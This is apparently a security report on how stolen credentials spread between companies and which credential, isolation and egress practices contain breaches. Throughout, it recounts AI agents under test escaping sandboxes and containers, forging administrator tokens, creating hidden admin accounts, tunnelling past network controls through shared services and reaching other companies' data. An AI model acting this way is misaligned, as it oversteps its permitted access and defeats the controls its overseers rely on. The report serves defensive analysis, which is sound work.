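Researchers had found weaknesses of both kinds before the 2026 incidents. In 2024 the security company Wiz used a malicious model to run code on Hugging Face's hosting service and found a possible route to other customers' models. It also found a way to read and alter other customers' requests at Replicate, another model host. Both companies fixed the problems. In July 2025 Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container take over the machine it ran on, and Nvidia released a fix that month. Competing cloud services used the same toolkit,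 so the flaw could have weakened the separation between customers at several of them.

Those were researchers' demonstrations, but attackers have since crossed similar boundaries. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents moved from Hugging Face's dataset workers to its internal clusters and downloaded a private file from a user's account. In October, the attacker at Railway used a build credential to read variables from other customers' builds. In both cases, much of the damage came from credentials or signing material that worked for more than one customer.

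### Does it matter whether the platform or its customer was at fault?

In a platform breach, an intruder gets through the provider's own defenses, which may put every customer at risk. A customer can also expose its own application while the platform works as designed. That is what happened on Modal's platform in July 2026. Dubach notes that the customer's application had an endpoint that the standard version of CyberGym lacks, so the customer's own setup seems to have created the opening. The application was also an attractive target because it hosted information related to the CyberGym benchmark, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported.

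The distinction matters to Modal's other customers because they would have had to check their own data and perhaps replace their keys if the agents had broken through Modal's isolation. Instead, closing one application was enough to remove the opening.

The cause mattered much less to Hugging Face, because a flaw in Modal's platform would have given the agents the same machine to attack from. The cause determined who could prevent a repeat, but a victim like Hugging Face needs someone to shut the machine down quickly, and the provider may be easier to find than an unknown customer.

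The owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package were in a similar position. Claude had registered a PyPI account and published the package as any user can, without breaking into PyPI. PyPI was still able to limit the harm by removing the package.

Providers also influence how often their customers make mistakes. A hosting company can require a login on every new endpoint unless the customer turns the requirement off. If it leaves endpoints open by default, some customers will forget to protect them, much as Vercel's customers left secrets readable when protection was optional. The customer would still be at fault, but the provider could have prevented many of these mistakes by changing one setting.

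## How often are AI credentials exposed, and how quickly are they used?

AI credentials are exposed very often, and thieves sometimes use them within hours. In 2025 programmers published about 1.28 million credentials for AI services in public code, and malware has copied millions of AI logins from people's computers. Thieves often use these credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense. Investigators have traced only a handful of exposures to a break-in at another company, though they probably miss many.

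Most of these counts come from companies that sell protection against leaks and stolen logins. They have the best data, but also a reason to publish large numbers.

### Keys in public code

The quickest way to give a program its AI key is to write the key into the code, where any reader can copy it. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), public commits on GitHub exposed 1,275,105 credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. (A commit is a set of changes to a project's code.)

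Public commits grew by 43%, which accounts for part of the rise. But leaked credentials of all kinds rose by only 34%, so AI keys are leaking more often even after allowing for the extra code. Inexperience may contribute, since GitGuardian's *AI secrets spread fast* reports that 54% of active developers made their first commit that year. GitHub blocks many uploads that contain a recognizable key, but keys from newer vendors are much more likely to get through.

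AI coding tools may make leaks more common. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, about double the usual 1.5%, according to daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks*. This doesn't show that the tool caused the extra leaks, since its users may be less experienced or work on projects that need more keys. GitGuardian attributes much of the leakage to people making decisions under time pressure.

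The scan covers only public code on GitHub. It would probably have missed the 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a dataset on Hugging Face. It also leaves out companies' private code, which is six times as likely to contain credentials, so an intruder who gets into private repositories may find far more. The count includes keys from anyone who uses an AI service, so it doesn't show how many came from AI companies.

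### How many leaked keys still work

Of the credentials GitGuardian found in 2022 and retested in early 2026, 64% still worked (Security Ledger, 2026). Organizations often hesitate to revoke a leaked key because they fear breaking a system that depends on it.

The 64% figure covers every kind of credential, and daily.dev's summary indicates that GitGuardian started with credentials that worked in 2022. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of newly leaked AI keys work.

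GitGuardian also examined a smaller sample more specific to AI, made up of public configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting AI tools to other services. Setup guides often tell users to put keys in these files. The files contained 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Some of the others may have expired, and some may be of kinds that GitGuardian cannot test.

If 8.8% of the 1.28 million AI credentials leaked in 2025 worked, thieves could have used about 112,000 of them. This estimate is rough because the MCP files also contain keys for services unrelated to AI, but it is probably a better starting point than the total.

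### Logins stolen from people's computers

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and tokens from an infected computer. These include session tokens, which websites use to recognize users who have already logged in. Like a stolen OAuth token, a stolen session token can let an attacker skip the second login check and may keep working after a password change.

Criminals trade the data that infostealers collect as logs, one for each infected machine. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a free sample of logs from 5,871 machines, which appeared on Telegram in August 2026 to attract paying subscribers. One log included data from the ChatGPT sessions of a user who had downloaded a computer game with an infostealer hidden in it. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that logs reach criminal markets within hours, and that brokers there check the logins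 and resell those that work.

In September 2026 SOCRadar published an analysis of more than a million infostealer records linked to AI services. It found more than 80,000 company domains (the part of a work email address that identifies the employer) in the records (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*). One employee with a ChatGPT account and an infected computer could be enough for a company's domain to appear.

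The finding is good evidence that infostealers have reached people at a very large number of organizations. As Antipov warns, it is not evidence that intruders entered 80,000 company networks. It also does not show how many of the logins still worked or whether anyone used them.

SOCRadar also examined 482 large companies in detail. It found 5,434 records belonging to about 1,500 work email addresses, or roughly three employees per company. Of these companies, 295 had appeared in logs within the previous 90 days. About 90% of the records involved OpenAI's services. SOCRadar attributes this to the services' popularity and to employees opening accounts without their employers' knowledge, rather than to a weakness in ChatGPT.

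Different units are used in other counts by SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026), SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report findings* and Flare (2026). All three companies sell security services.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| SOCRadar's September analysis, via Antipov | Company domains in records linked to AI services | More than 80,000 |
| SOCRadar, July | Stolen credential records tied to OpenAI in 2025 | More than 3.1 million |
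| SpyCloud | Logins and cookies for AI tools | 6.2 million |
| Flare | Infostealer logs from 2025 with company sign-on credentials | 2.05 million of 18.7 million |

Adding these numbers together would count many thefts more than once, because criminals copy and resell the same logs and a single account can produce several records.

The number of credentials each infection exposes may be the most important figure for spread between companies. SpyCloud counted 13.2 million new infections, averaging about 50 exposed credentials each, so a single computer can give a thief access to accounts at dozens of companies. In Flare's sample, about 11% of logs included credentials for a company's sign-on system, which may give access to many of its applications.

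### Why thieves want AI access

Sysdig, a cloud security company, uses the term LLMjacking for running large language models (LLMs) through someone else's account without permission. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, which Sysdig published in 2024, described some thieves who wanted free access for themselves and others who sold it to people who had been banned by AI companies or lived in sanctioned countries. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day.

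Some organizations have since faced bills that large. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its security investigation business. Daily charges passed $100,000 in some of these cases, and total charges at some organizations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

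Thieves profit by selling access to models that another company pays for. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, a reseller paying for its own access would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the bill. In another case, thieves sent more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or at least 17 a second.

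Google has started to see thieves specialize. Some steal access, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers". These are in effect criminal AI gateways that pool stolen keys and resell access through a single connection. Their customers may not know whose account they are using, and the victim may have trouble finding out who sent the requests.

Some victims had never used the AI services that appeared on their bills. The thieves had stolen general cloud credentials and used them to turn on the services. Counts of leaked AI keys therefore understate how many credentials can give a thief access to AI models.

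Thieves can also use stolen computing power to avoid being watched. Google suspects that one China-linked group put an openly available model on victims' cloud machines, where no AI company could monitor what the group did with it. At Railway, the suspected motive was to sell keys for distillation.

Google's cases show how expensive the abuse can be, but not how common it is, because companies are more likely to call in investigators after a huge bill than a small one. There is also some evidence of smaller thefts. In August 2026 Anthropic revoked stolen Claude sessions, removed the affected users' saved payment methods and refunded unauthorized charges. It attributed the thefts to ordinary infostealers on the users' computers.

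### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign from the second quarter of that year in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. Google suspects the attacker was after money. The attacker first broke into one organization's cloud systems, then set up an AI coding chatbot there with a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

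The agents then scanned for targets and collected credentials. They fixed technical problems and changed internet addresses without waiting for a person. In under six hours, they took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

AI contributed mainly by keeping the operation running without an operator. The AI did not choose the goal, and the attacker had already broken into the first organization. That break-in helped the attacker reach other organizations, because the agents' traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate. OpenAI's agents used the container on Modal in much the same way.

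The six-hour figure measures how long the theft took. The October attack on LiteLLM gives a better idea of how soon thieves use what they steal, since the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious release.

### Fifty thousand credentials in ten days

From November 9 to 19, 2026, attackers took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers. The credentials were keys for AI platforms, cloud services, databases, payment systems and cryptocurrency, according to CloudSEK's *React2Keys*. The attackers got in through a flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw had been public for almost a year, but the victims had not installed the fix.

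CloudSEK sells security services, but its evidence is unusually direct. Its researchers got into the attackers' systems and recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026). The log is much better evidence of what the attackers stole than of what they did with it. The 19,000 "victims" in CloudSEK's headline are servers, which it has linked to a little over 400 organizations.

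The attackers behind the React2Keys campaign automated their tools with AI and used AI services to test the stolen keys, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials* (2026). *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the victims paid for most of the campaign. Stolen AI access can therefore help pay for further thefts, which gives criminals another reason to want it.

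*React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attackers checking valuable credentials and stockpiling them, so they may not have used every stolen credential quickly. The theft could lead to new break-ins for as long as the keys work.

It is less clear that AI made the theft faster. In a separate campaign through the same flaw, conventional software took credentials from at least 766 servers without human involvement once it had found a target, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Red Hot Cyber reported that attackers used related flaws to compromise 59,128 servers in less than two days in December 2025. That is about three times as many as React2Keys in a fifth of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the React flaw was new in December and fewer companies had fixed it.

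AI may help attackers more after the theft, when they have to work out which of thousands of keys are worth using. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code and another AI agent, OpenClaw, to run and improve a similar operation. The system checked stolen access and ranked the most valuable victims. A thief without such help might never notice that one key among 50,000 opened a software supplier's release system. With it, more of the exposures that now cause no harm could lead to a breach at another company.

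### How many exposures lead to another company?

Nearly every case of LLMjacking involves using one company's key to access another company's service, but the main harm is usually a bill for the usage. Publicly recorded cases of an intruder going on to reach a second company's systems or data are much rarer.

The clearest cases are the breaches at Hugging Face and Vercel and the October attack on LiteLLM. All three involved ordinary kinds of leaks or infections, of which security companies count millions.

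Dividing the known cases by those millions of exposed credentials would not give a useful rate. Many of the credentials no longer work, and several records may refer to the same account. The number of known cases is also too low, because a case becomes known only if a company notices that somebody misused a valid credential, traces it to its source and tells the public.

The evidence suggests that any one leaked key is unlikely to lead to a breach at another company, but the total number of such cases may not be small. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 112,000 working keys estimated earlier did so, a single year's leaks on GitHub would result in about 11 cases. Nobody has measured the real proportion.

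## Which credential practices stop a theft at one company from working at another?

The most dependable practices are narrow permissions, which limit what a stolen credential can do, and prompt revocation, which stops it from working at all. Short lifetimes and tokens tied to a secret key mainly help against a thief who copies a credential and uses it elsewhere later. They help much less against an intruder who still controls the machine that uses the credential, because that intruder can keep getting new ones. Several of the documented thefts succeeded because a company had overlooked one credential while protecting the rest.

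### Narrow permissions

A developer narrows a credential by listing the actions the program needs and allowing only those. Every system that accepts the credential has to enforce the limits.

LiteLLM's agents only needed to propose code changes, but the token they used belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organization. Jensen and Wang report that the October attacker first tried to get a change to the release repository approved, but failed because few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off those restrictions. With a token that could only propose changes, the attacker probably couldn't have published the malicious release.

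A narrow token might still have let the attacker steal more credentials. Proposing a change usually requires writing to a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and the attacker used branches to run automated jobs that collected any secrets the jobs could access. To prevent this, LiteLLM would also have had to keep secrets away from jobs that run unreviewed code.

Companies can limit how many times a credential works as well as what it can do. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) counts 181 enrollments with the VPN key that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face. The enrollments began on July 11, within minutes of the agents reading the key and more than a day before they enrolled the container on Modal. Hugging Face therefore had only minutes to revoke the key before its first use. A key that expires after enrolling one machine would have prevented at least 180 of the enrollments,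 though the agents may have needed only one.

Narrow permissions offer little protection when any user is allowed to take the harmful action. For example, the agents needed the 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens only to upload datasets.

### Separate credentials, stored separately

If two programs share a credential, anyone who steals it from one can do whatever either is allowed to do. Sharing also makes misuse harder to trace and stop, as OpenAI found with the credential its test agents shared.

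Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, points to a similar weakness at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had given its cluster access tool one credential with full administrator rights to many clusters, and the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second. OpenAI describes narrower, read-only access to one cluster. Delinea's broader description is probably right about what the credential allowed, because it relays what Hugging Face wrote about its own settings.

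Separate credentials protect a company much less if it keeps them all in one place. A single stored object in Hugging Face's cluster held 136 keys, including the VPN key and the access tool's credential, so anyone who could read one could read them all. Hugging Face traced everything the agents did afterwards to that read. If it had split the keys among several stores with different permissions, the agents would probably still have got some, because they fully controlled a machine and could read whatever its programs could.

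Delinea suggests measuring this risk directly. Any flaw that lets an outsider read a program's files exposes at least the credentials stored there, so a company can count those credentials in advance and remove any the program doesn't need.

### How much does a short lifetime help?

After the Hugging Face intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended short-lived credentials, narrow permissions, and closer monitoring of programs' accounts. Short-lived credentials help less when the thief acts quickly.

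Suppose a token lasts for a time T, and a thief steals it at a random moment in that time and first uses it after a delay d. The token still works only if the thief stole it in the first T − d of its life. The share of stolen tokens that still work is therefore 1 − d/T, or zero if d is longer than T.

In October, the LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious release. With that delay between theft and use, a 24-hour token stolen at a random point in its life would have about an 81% chance (19.5/24) of still working. For comparison, OpenAI's agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board within 26 minutes of obtaining them.

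| Token lifetime | Still working after 26 minutes | Still working after 4.5 hours | Average time left after 4.5 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 57% | 0% | None |
| 12 hours | 96% | 63% | 2.3 hours |
| 24 hours | 98% | 81% | 7.9 hours |
| 90 days | 99.98% | 99.8% | 45 days |

The last column averages over all stolen tokens, counting expired ones as zero. Tokens that still work have between zero and T − d left, with an average of half of T − d. Multiplying that average by the share of tokens that still work gives (T − d)²/2T. A 24-hour token gives the thief about eight hours on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day key, even though the share that still work is only slightly lower. The difference in time matters if the thief wants to sell the access or has thousands of credentials to sort through.

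The 4.5-hour delay is a maximum because it is measured from when the attacker uploaded the package, not from when a victim installed it. Someone who installed the release just before PyPI blocked it would have lost credentials less than three hours before that first test. One-hour tokens stolen then would still have expired by the time of the test.

Even a credential with a fairly long lifetime can expire before a slow thief uses it. The attacker used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after its exposure, so a 90-day key would have expired at least 46 days earlier.

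### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that theft happens at a random moment, but malware often finds fresh tokens because many programs request a token when they start. The malware in LiteLLM's October release also ran whenever Python started, according to Microsoft's analysis, which Martin cites. If a thief always steals a new token and uses it 4.5 hours later, a 24-hour token will always work, but a one-hour token will have expired.

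Short-lived credentials also do little to stop an intruder who stays inside the system. LiteLLM reports that the October malware stole credentials and also installed tools for controlling the machine remotely. An intruder with such control could collect each new token as the program received it. At Hugging Face, the agents used the cluster's token service to issue themselves tokens that lasted 24 hours. They spent about two and a half days in the company's systems, so three tokens in a row would have covered their stay.

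Systems that renew tokens can have flaws. In June, OpenAI's agents became administrators of the company's package service because the service renewed a forged token without properly checking its signature. With OAuth, the refresh token's lifetime often matters more than the access token's.

### Getting tokens without a stored key

A program that gets short-lived tokens by presenting a permanent key still has a permanent key for a thief to take. Workload identity federation removes that key by having the platform that runs a program vouch for it. It works as follows:

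1. An administrator gives the receiving service a rule in advance, such as "accept the release job from this code repository."
2. When the job runs, its platform gives it a signed statement that identifies the job and the service it wants to use. The statement expires within minutes.
3. The service checks the signature and compares the statement with the rule.
4. If they match, the service issues a short-lived token with limited permissions.

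PyPI's Trusted Publishing replaces permanent publishing credentials with tokens that last 15 minutes. It could have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM, because the malicious scanner would have had no permanent publishing credentials to read. But LiteLLM would also have had to run the scanner and the release as separate jobs, because a malicious program inside the release job can request a token too.

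After March, LiteLLM announced a new pipeline with isolated environments, and the Korean forum post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) indicates that it also adopted Trusted Publishing. Neither change stopped the October attack. By then the attacker controlled accounts that could start and approve a real release, so PyPI had no reason to refuse it.

With federation, the risk therefore comes from whoever controls the job or the rule, rather than whoever holds a key. The attack on Qubole's customers showed that a broad rule can be as dangerous as a powerful key.

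The platform also has to distinguish between the programs it runs. Cloud providers commonly give each machine temporary credentials through a local address, and any program on the machine that can reach the address can request them. The agents requested them from inside a Hugging Face worker and got an identity with more permissions than the worker's own. Delinea considers blocking that address the most effective single fix in the attack chain, and it requires only a change of settings. Hugging Face has since blocked it for all its workloads.

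### Tokens tied to a key

Another way to make a copied token useless is to issue it for one private key, which the program using the token never sends to anyone. The program proves that it has the key each time it uses the token, and the receiving service rejects the token without that proof.

Two internet standards describe how to do this. In RFC 8705, from 2020, the program proves its identity with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, a method called mutual TLS. The authorization server records a fingerprint of that certificate in the token. The service receiving the token checks that the fingerprint matches the certificate used for the connection.

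RFC 9449 (2023) describes DPoP, or "demonstrating proof of possession". For each request, the program signs a small proof that includes the address, the type of request and the time. The token contains a fingerprint of the program's public key, so the service can check that the right key signed the proof. DPoP can be easier to use when another company, such as Cloudflare, ends the encrypted connection before passing the request along, because the proof travels with the request.

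Either method would have helped most where a thief had only the token. The Hugging Face users whose tokens ended up in a public dataset would have been much safer, unless they had published their private keys too. The agents also couldn't have shared a working token on their message board without sharing its key.

Requiring a private key to use a token gives less protection when malware can copy both. The malicious LiteLLM packages searched whole machines for keys and tokens, so a private key in an ordinary file would have offered little extra security. A company can instead keep the key in a hardware chip that signs with it but won't release it. An intruder who runs code on that machine can still use the token there, but not on another machine.

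The Vercel breach falls somewhere between these cases. The intruder took OAuth tokens from Context.ai's Amazon account. Binding those tokens to a key would have made them useless to the intruder if Context.ai had kept the key out of reach, but would have changed little if the intruder could also use the key.

### Protecting signing keys

A thief with a stolen signing key can get around all the limits on tokens by issuing a new token with a new expiry date and tying it to the thief's own key. OpenAI's agents stole the package service's signing key on July 13. Six days later, agents running a different unreleased model found leftover key material in storage that anyone on the network could read. They used it to create a new administrator token, which they could have done even if every token from July 13 had expired.

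OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program running on the service because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. During the same July 19 run, agents obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud secrets store and its identity system.

The agents also got a signing key from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face and OpenAI differ on how the agents used it. According to Delinea, Hugging Face observed the agents using forged tokens to read only their own private datasets. OpenAI reports that agents used a forged token to download a private file from a user's account. OpenAI's account is later and more specific, so it seems safer to assume that the forged tokens gave the agents access to at least one other user's data.

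Delinea recommends keeping signing keys out of programs. A program can instead send data to a separate signing service and get back a signature. An intruder inside the program could still request signatures, but only while inside, and the signing service would record each request. This would probably have prevented the reuse at OpenAI on July 19, because the July 13 intruders would have had no key to leave behind.

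Companies also sign software with such keys. LiteLLM replaced the key for its ready-to-run copies on October 23, and by November 15 it had begun signing releases without a stored key. In this "keyless" method, a build job proves its identity much as it does in federation and gets a signing certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. But keyless signing would not have exposed the October release as malicious, because LiteLLM's real pipeline built and signed it.

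### Limits on OAuth grants

A company can limit OAuth grants by requiring an administrator to approve each new app, refusing apps that ask for broad access, and ending grants that nobody has renewed. Trend Micro recommends treating every authorized app as a supplier, which means reviewing it before approval, reauthorizing it periodically, and watching for unusual use.

Approval and narrow scopes would have been the most useful limits for Vercel. Periodic reauthorization might have helped if the employee who approved Context.ai's app had stopped using it, but an employee who still used it would have routinely renewed the grant, and the token would have kept working.

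The issuer can also replace the refresh token each time an app uses it. If the thief and the real app both hold the same token, the second one to use it presents a token that has already been replaced, and the issuer can cancel the grant. But this depends on the real app still being in use. Context.ai closed its consumer product in March, so its app might never have presented the stolen token again. It would have been more reliable for Context.ai to revoke every grant through Google when it closed the product.

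### Finding and revoking leaked keys

Many issuers give their keys a recognizable format, such as a fixed prefix followed by random characters. A scanner can search public code for that format and send any match to the issuer, which checks whether the key still works. The issuer can then disable the key or warn its owner.

Disabling a leaked key is much more dependable than warning its owner. GitGuardian found that 64% of the leaked credentials it retested still worked after about four years, which suggests that owners often ignore warnings or never receive them. But automatic revocation can break a working application without notice, so an issuer may prefer to send a warning when an important application depends on the key.

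Scanning could have found the exposed credentials that OpenAI's agents used in July. Hugging Face both issued the 14 user tokens and hosted the dataset that contained them, so it could have scanned for them without anyone else's help. Organization 1's exposed credential was in an archive of a public text-sharing site, which an issuer can also search.

It would have helped LiteLLM less. The exposed master key belonged to a system that LiteLLM ran itself, so no outside issuer could revoke it. LiteLLM had also already found the leak, and failed only at the last step.

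Scanners also can't detect keys that a thief keeps private. They may find the keys later if somebody posts them, which could explain the warning that one Vercel customer reported receiving from OpenAI. Trend Micro argues that companies should treat such warnings as an early sign of a possible breach at a supplier. A warning is especially informative if the customer stored the key in only one place, because the leak probably came from there.

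### Complete rotation

Deleting an exposed key from public view does not stop the service from accepting it. LiteLLM overwrote the change that contained its master key in May, but anyone who had copied the file still had the key. Jensen and Wang link to the original version in their October account, so apparently anyone with its address could still read it. GitHub commonly keeps overwritten changes, and other people's copies of a repository can too.

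A company that replaces a credential also has to disable the old one. SOCRadar says the March attack on LiteLLM began because an old credential still worked after it was replaced. A complete rotation has to cover every credential the intruder could have reached, and the order of the steps matters.

The first step is to remove the intruder's software, which could otherwise steal the new credentials. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises anyone who ran the October release to delete the malicious files, reinstall LiteLLM, and then replace every secret the machine could reach. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials, then began a broader rotation of credentials.

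Next, the company has to find every program that uses the credential, or revoking it will break something. It also has to find where the thief put copies, because those may reveal other stolen credentials. OpenAI's agents stored Hugging Face's credentials on their message board and in the Organization 1 account, and put encrypted secrets in public repositories for other agents to download.

The company should then revoke the old credential before creating its replacement. If it creates the replacement first, an intruder can use the old credential to copy the new one, as may have happened to the Trivy team. Revoking first interrupts the service. If the service can't stop, the company can prepare the replacement in a system that the old credential can't open and then switch quickly.

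Finally, the company has to look for access that the intruder created with the credential. Tokens that a service has already issued may keep working after the key used to obtain them is revoked, and new accounts can have their own passwords. On July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. If it had revoked only the credentials it knew the agents had stolen, the agents could have used those accounts to get back in.

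LiteLLM took the broadest approach after the October attack. It removed every member but one from its GitHub organization and set out to revoke all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it didn't think the attacker had reached. This is very disruptive, but it doesn't depend on guessing correctly which credentials the attacker saw.

### Support and cost

AI platforms support some of these practices better than others. OpenAI and Hugging Face let users restrict what a key can do. GitHub sends leaked keys it recognizes to participating issuers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that use models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can authenticate with temporary cloud credentials instead of a stored model key. Since 2025, Amazon's model service, Bedrock, has also offered keys that last up to 12 hours, but it lets customers create permanent ones too.

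Developers who connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic have traditionally used bearer keys that last until somebody revokes them. These keys are easy to copy into a program, which helps explain why they are popular and why so many leak. A customer can't adopt key-bound tokens alone, because the issuer has to make changes too.

Some improvements take very little work, such as blocking the local address that gave the agents a Hugging Face machine's credentials. LiteLLM moved to keyless signing less than four weeks after the attack. Replacing stored credentials can take much more work. Trend Micro estimates that a company with 50 projects may keep 500 to 1,500 credentials on a hosting platform. At ten minutes each, replacing them all would take 83 to 250 hours, not counting outages. Replacing a signing key can be harder still, because every system that checks its signatures has to change at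 about the same time.

An AI gateway can stop storing keys only if all the providers it connects to accept federated identities. In the earlier example, a gateway held 300 keys for 100 customers at three providers. If two of the providers accepted federated identities, the gateway would need to store only 100 keys. But the customers' accounts at those two providers would trust the gateway, so an intruder who controlled it could still use those accounts. The customers would be safer after the intruder left, because there would be 200 fewer keys to steal and replace.

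## Which isolation and software-supply practices contain a breach?

The most useful isolation practice is to block machines that run untrusted code from contacting outside systems by any route, including through a service that forwards their requests. The most useful practice for software packages is to wait a few days before installing a new version, unless it fixes a flaw that attackers may already be using. A company can do both without first recognizing an attack, which matters because many of the thefts looked like normal activity.

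Companies usually design isolation to keep intruders out of their own systems. To limit spread between companies, they also have to stop a compromised machine from attacking anyone else, which can take different controls. For example, a login page that keeps strangers off a server doesn't stop an intruder who is already there from connecting to another company's systems.

### Dividing the network

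Network segmentation divides a company's systems into groups and allows only approved traffic between them. A model hub might let the machines that preview uploaded files access its file storage but not its source code. An intruder on one of those machines would have to break through another barrier to reach the code.

Segmentation fails if one tool can control every segment. Hugging Face ran several clusters, but a shared tool had administrator rights in them because of what noze describes as a provisioning error. The agents also installed self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so cleaning one machine would not have removed them.

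After the attack, Hugging Face tightened its clusters' admission controls, the rules a cluster applies before it starts a new program. These rules can block any program that requests access to the machine's whole disk, even if the request comes with a valid credential. The agents started a program with such access, so a strict rule might have blocked them. But they also had administrator rights, and an administrator can often change the rules. The rules offer more protection if changing them requires a separate account.

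### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox is supposed to keep code from taking over the machine it runs on. OpenAI reports that on July 9, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The controls worked even though the agent controlled the machine, which suggests that OpenAI enforced them outside that machine. The agent got out through the package service.

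Ten days later, agents broke out of a container belonging to the package service. According to Horatau, they adapted a publicly known flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. On July 20 OpenAI began requiring every workload in that research environment to run in a micro VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

Better sandboxes would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. The agents seem not to have escaped the customer's container on Modal, but they still used it as their base. A virtual machine limits what code can do to its host, but someone still has to decide which systems the code may contact.

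### What a processing worker can read

Hugging Face's dataset workers had a filter that limited where they could load data from. As noze explains, it checked remote addresses but not the location of files on the worker itself, so a malicious dataset could make the worker read its own configuration. The filter's designers were probably guarding against a different attack.

To keep credentials away from the program that opens uploads, a platform can divide the work between two programs. The first fetches the file and passes it to the second, which makes the preview and passes it back. The second program has no credentials, no network connection and no access to other files, so an attacker who takes control of it can read only the file they uploaded. The first program still needs a credential, so it must treat the preview as untrusted too.

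The trade publication cloudmagazin (2026) recommends that processing workers run only vetted code, hold no credentials for a whole cluster, and have tightly restricted outbound access. Vetting would probably have stopped the agents from running commands through a dataset's settings. It would not have stopped their first theft of credentials, which only required the worker to read a file. Removing the credentials would have helped in both cases. It also avoids the main drawback of vetting, which is that users can't preview unusual datasets until somebody approves the code.

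### How a machine without internet access can reach the internet

If a machine can contact a shared service that can contact the internet, the machine may be able to reach the internet through the service. This is called transitive access, and it was how OpenAI's agents got out.

Egress controls have to cover both a machine and every service it can use. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test machines with no direct internet access. Each can contact a package service, a job queue and a file store, and only the package service can contact the internet. That gives all 1,000 machines a possible way out. Disconnecting the package service from the internet would close this route, but tightening the rules on the machines' direct internet connections would not.

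The agents used the same idea outside OpenAI. When Hugging Face's network blocked direct outbound traffic, they relayed it through an application hosted on Hugging Face's own platform, according to noze. They also used a public website-screenshot service to fetch pages, then read the results from the screenshots.

Blocking outbound traffic to addresses with a bad reputation, as many companies do, would not have helped much here, because the agents communicated through popular public services. Allowing only approved destinations is stricter, but a company that uses Hugging Face has to approve Hugging Face, and the agents sent instructions through datasets there. The company could narrow the rule by allowing downloads only from particular repositories and blocking uploads.

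OpenAI now plans to limit high-risk workloads to a cached internet service and to let other workloads fetch live pages only case by case. Live fetching is riskier even if the service only reads pages, because a program can send data out in the address it requests.

OpenAI had already tried to repair the package service without disconnecting it. The rebuilt copy blocked the paths that agents had exploited, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6. About 35 hours later, an agent reached a public website through the service. The repair had fixed only the known flaws. Removing the outside connection would have prevented agents from using most of the others to get out. OpenAI blocked access to the service on July 20 and later removed it from the environment.

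### Why two controls can fail together

Any control can fail, so security engineers add a second one. The second control helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose each of two controls fails in 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of attacks. If a single flaw defeats both controls, both fail in 1% of attacks, so the second control adds no protection.

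Most real pairs of controls fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. If each control has a failure rate p, and a share s of those failures comes from a common cause, the chance that both fail is about sp + ((1 − s)p)². The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Attacks in which both controls fail |
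|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

If two controls share even 10% of their failures, both are about eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if they failed independently. Halving each control's failure rate would then reduce double failures from 0.11% to about 0.05%. Removing the common cause would reduce them to 0.01%, even if neither control became more reliable. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a company should look for shared weaknesses before spending heavily on improving each control.

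At OpenAI, the package service was a way around both the sandbox and the network controls, so they were not two separate barriers. LiteLLM's two-person approval failed similarly in October, because the attacker had stolen both engineers' tokens in the same break-in.

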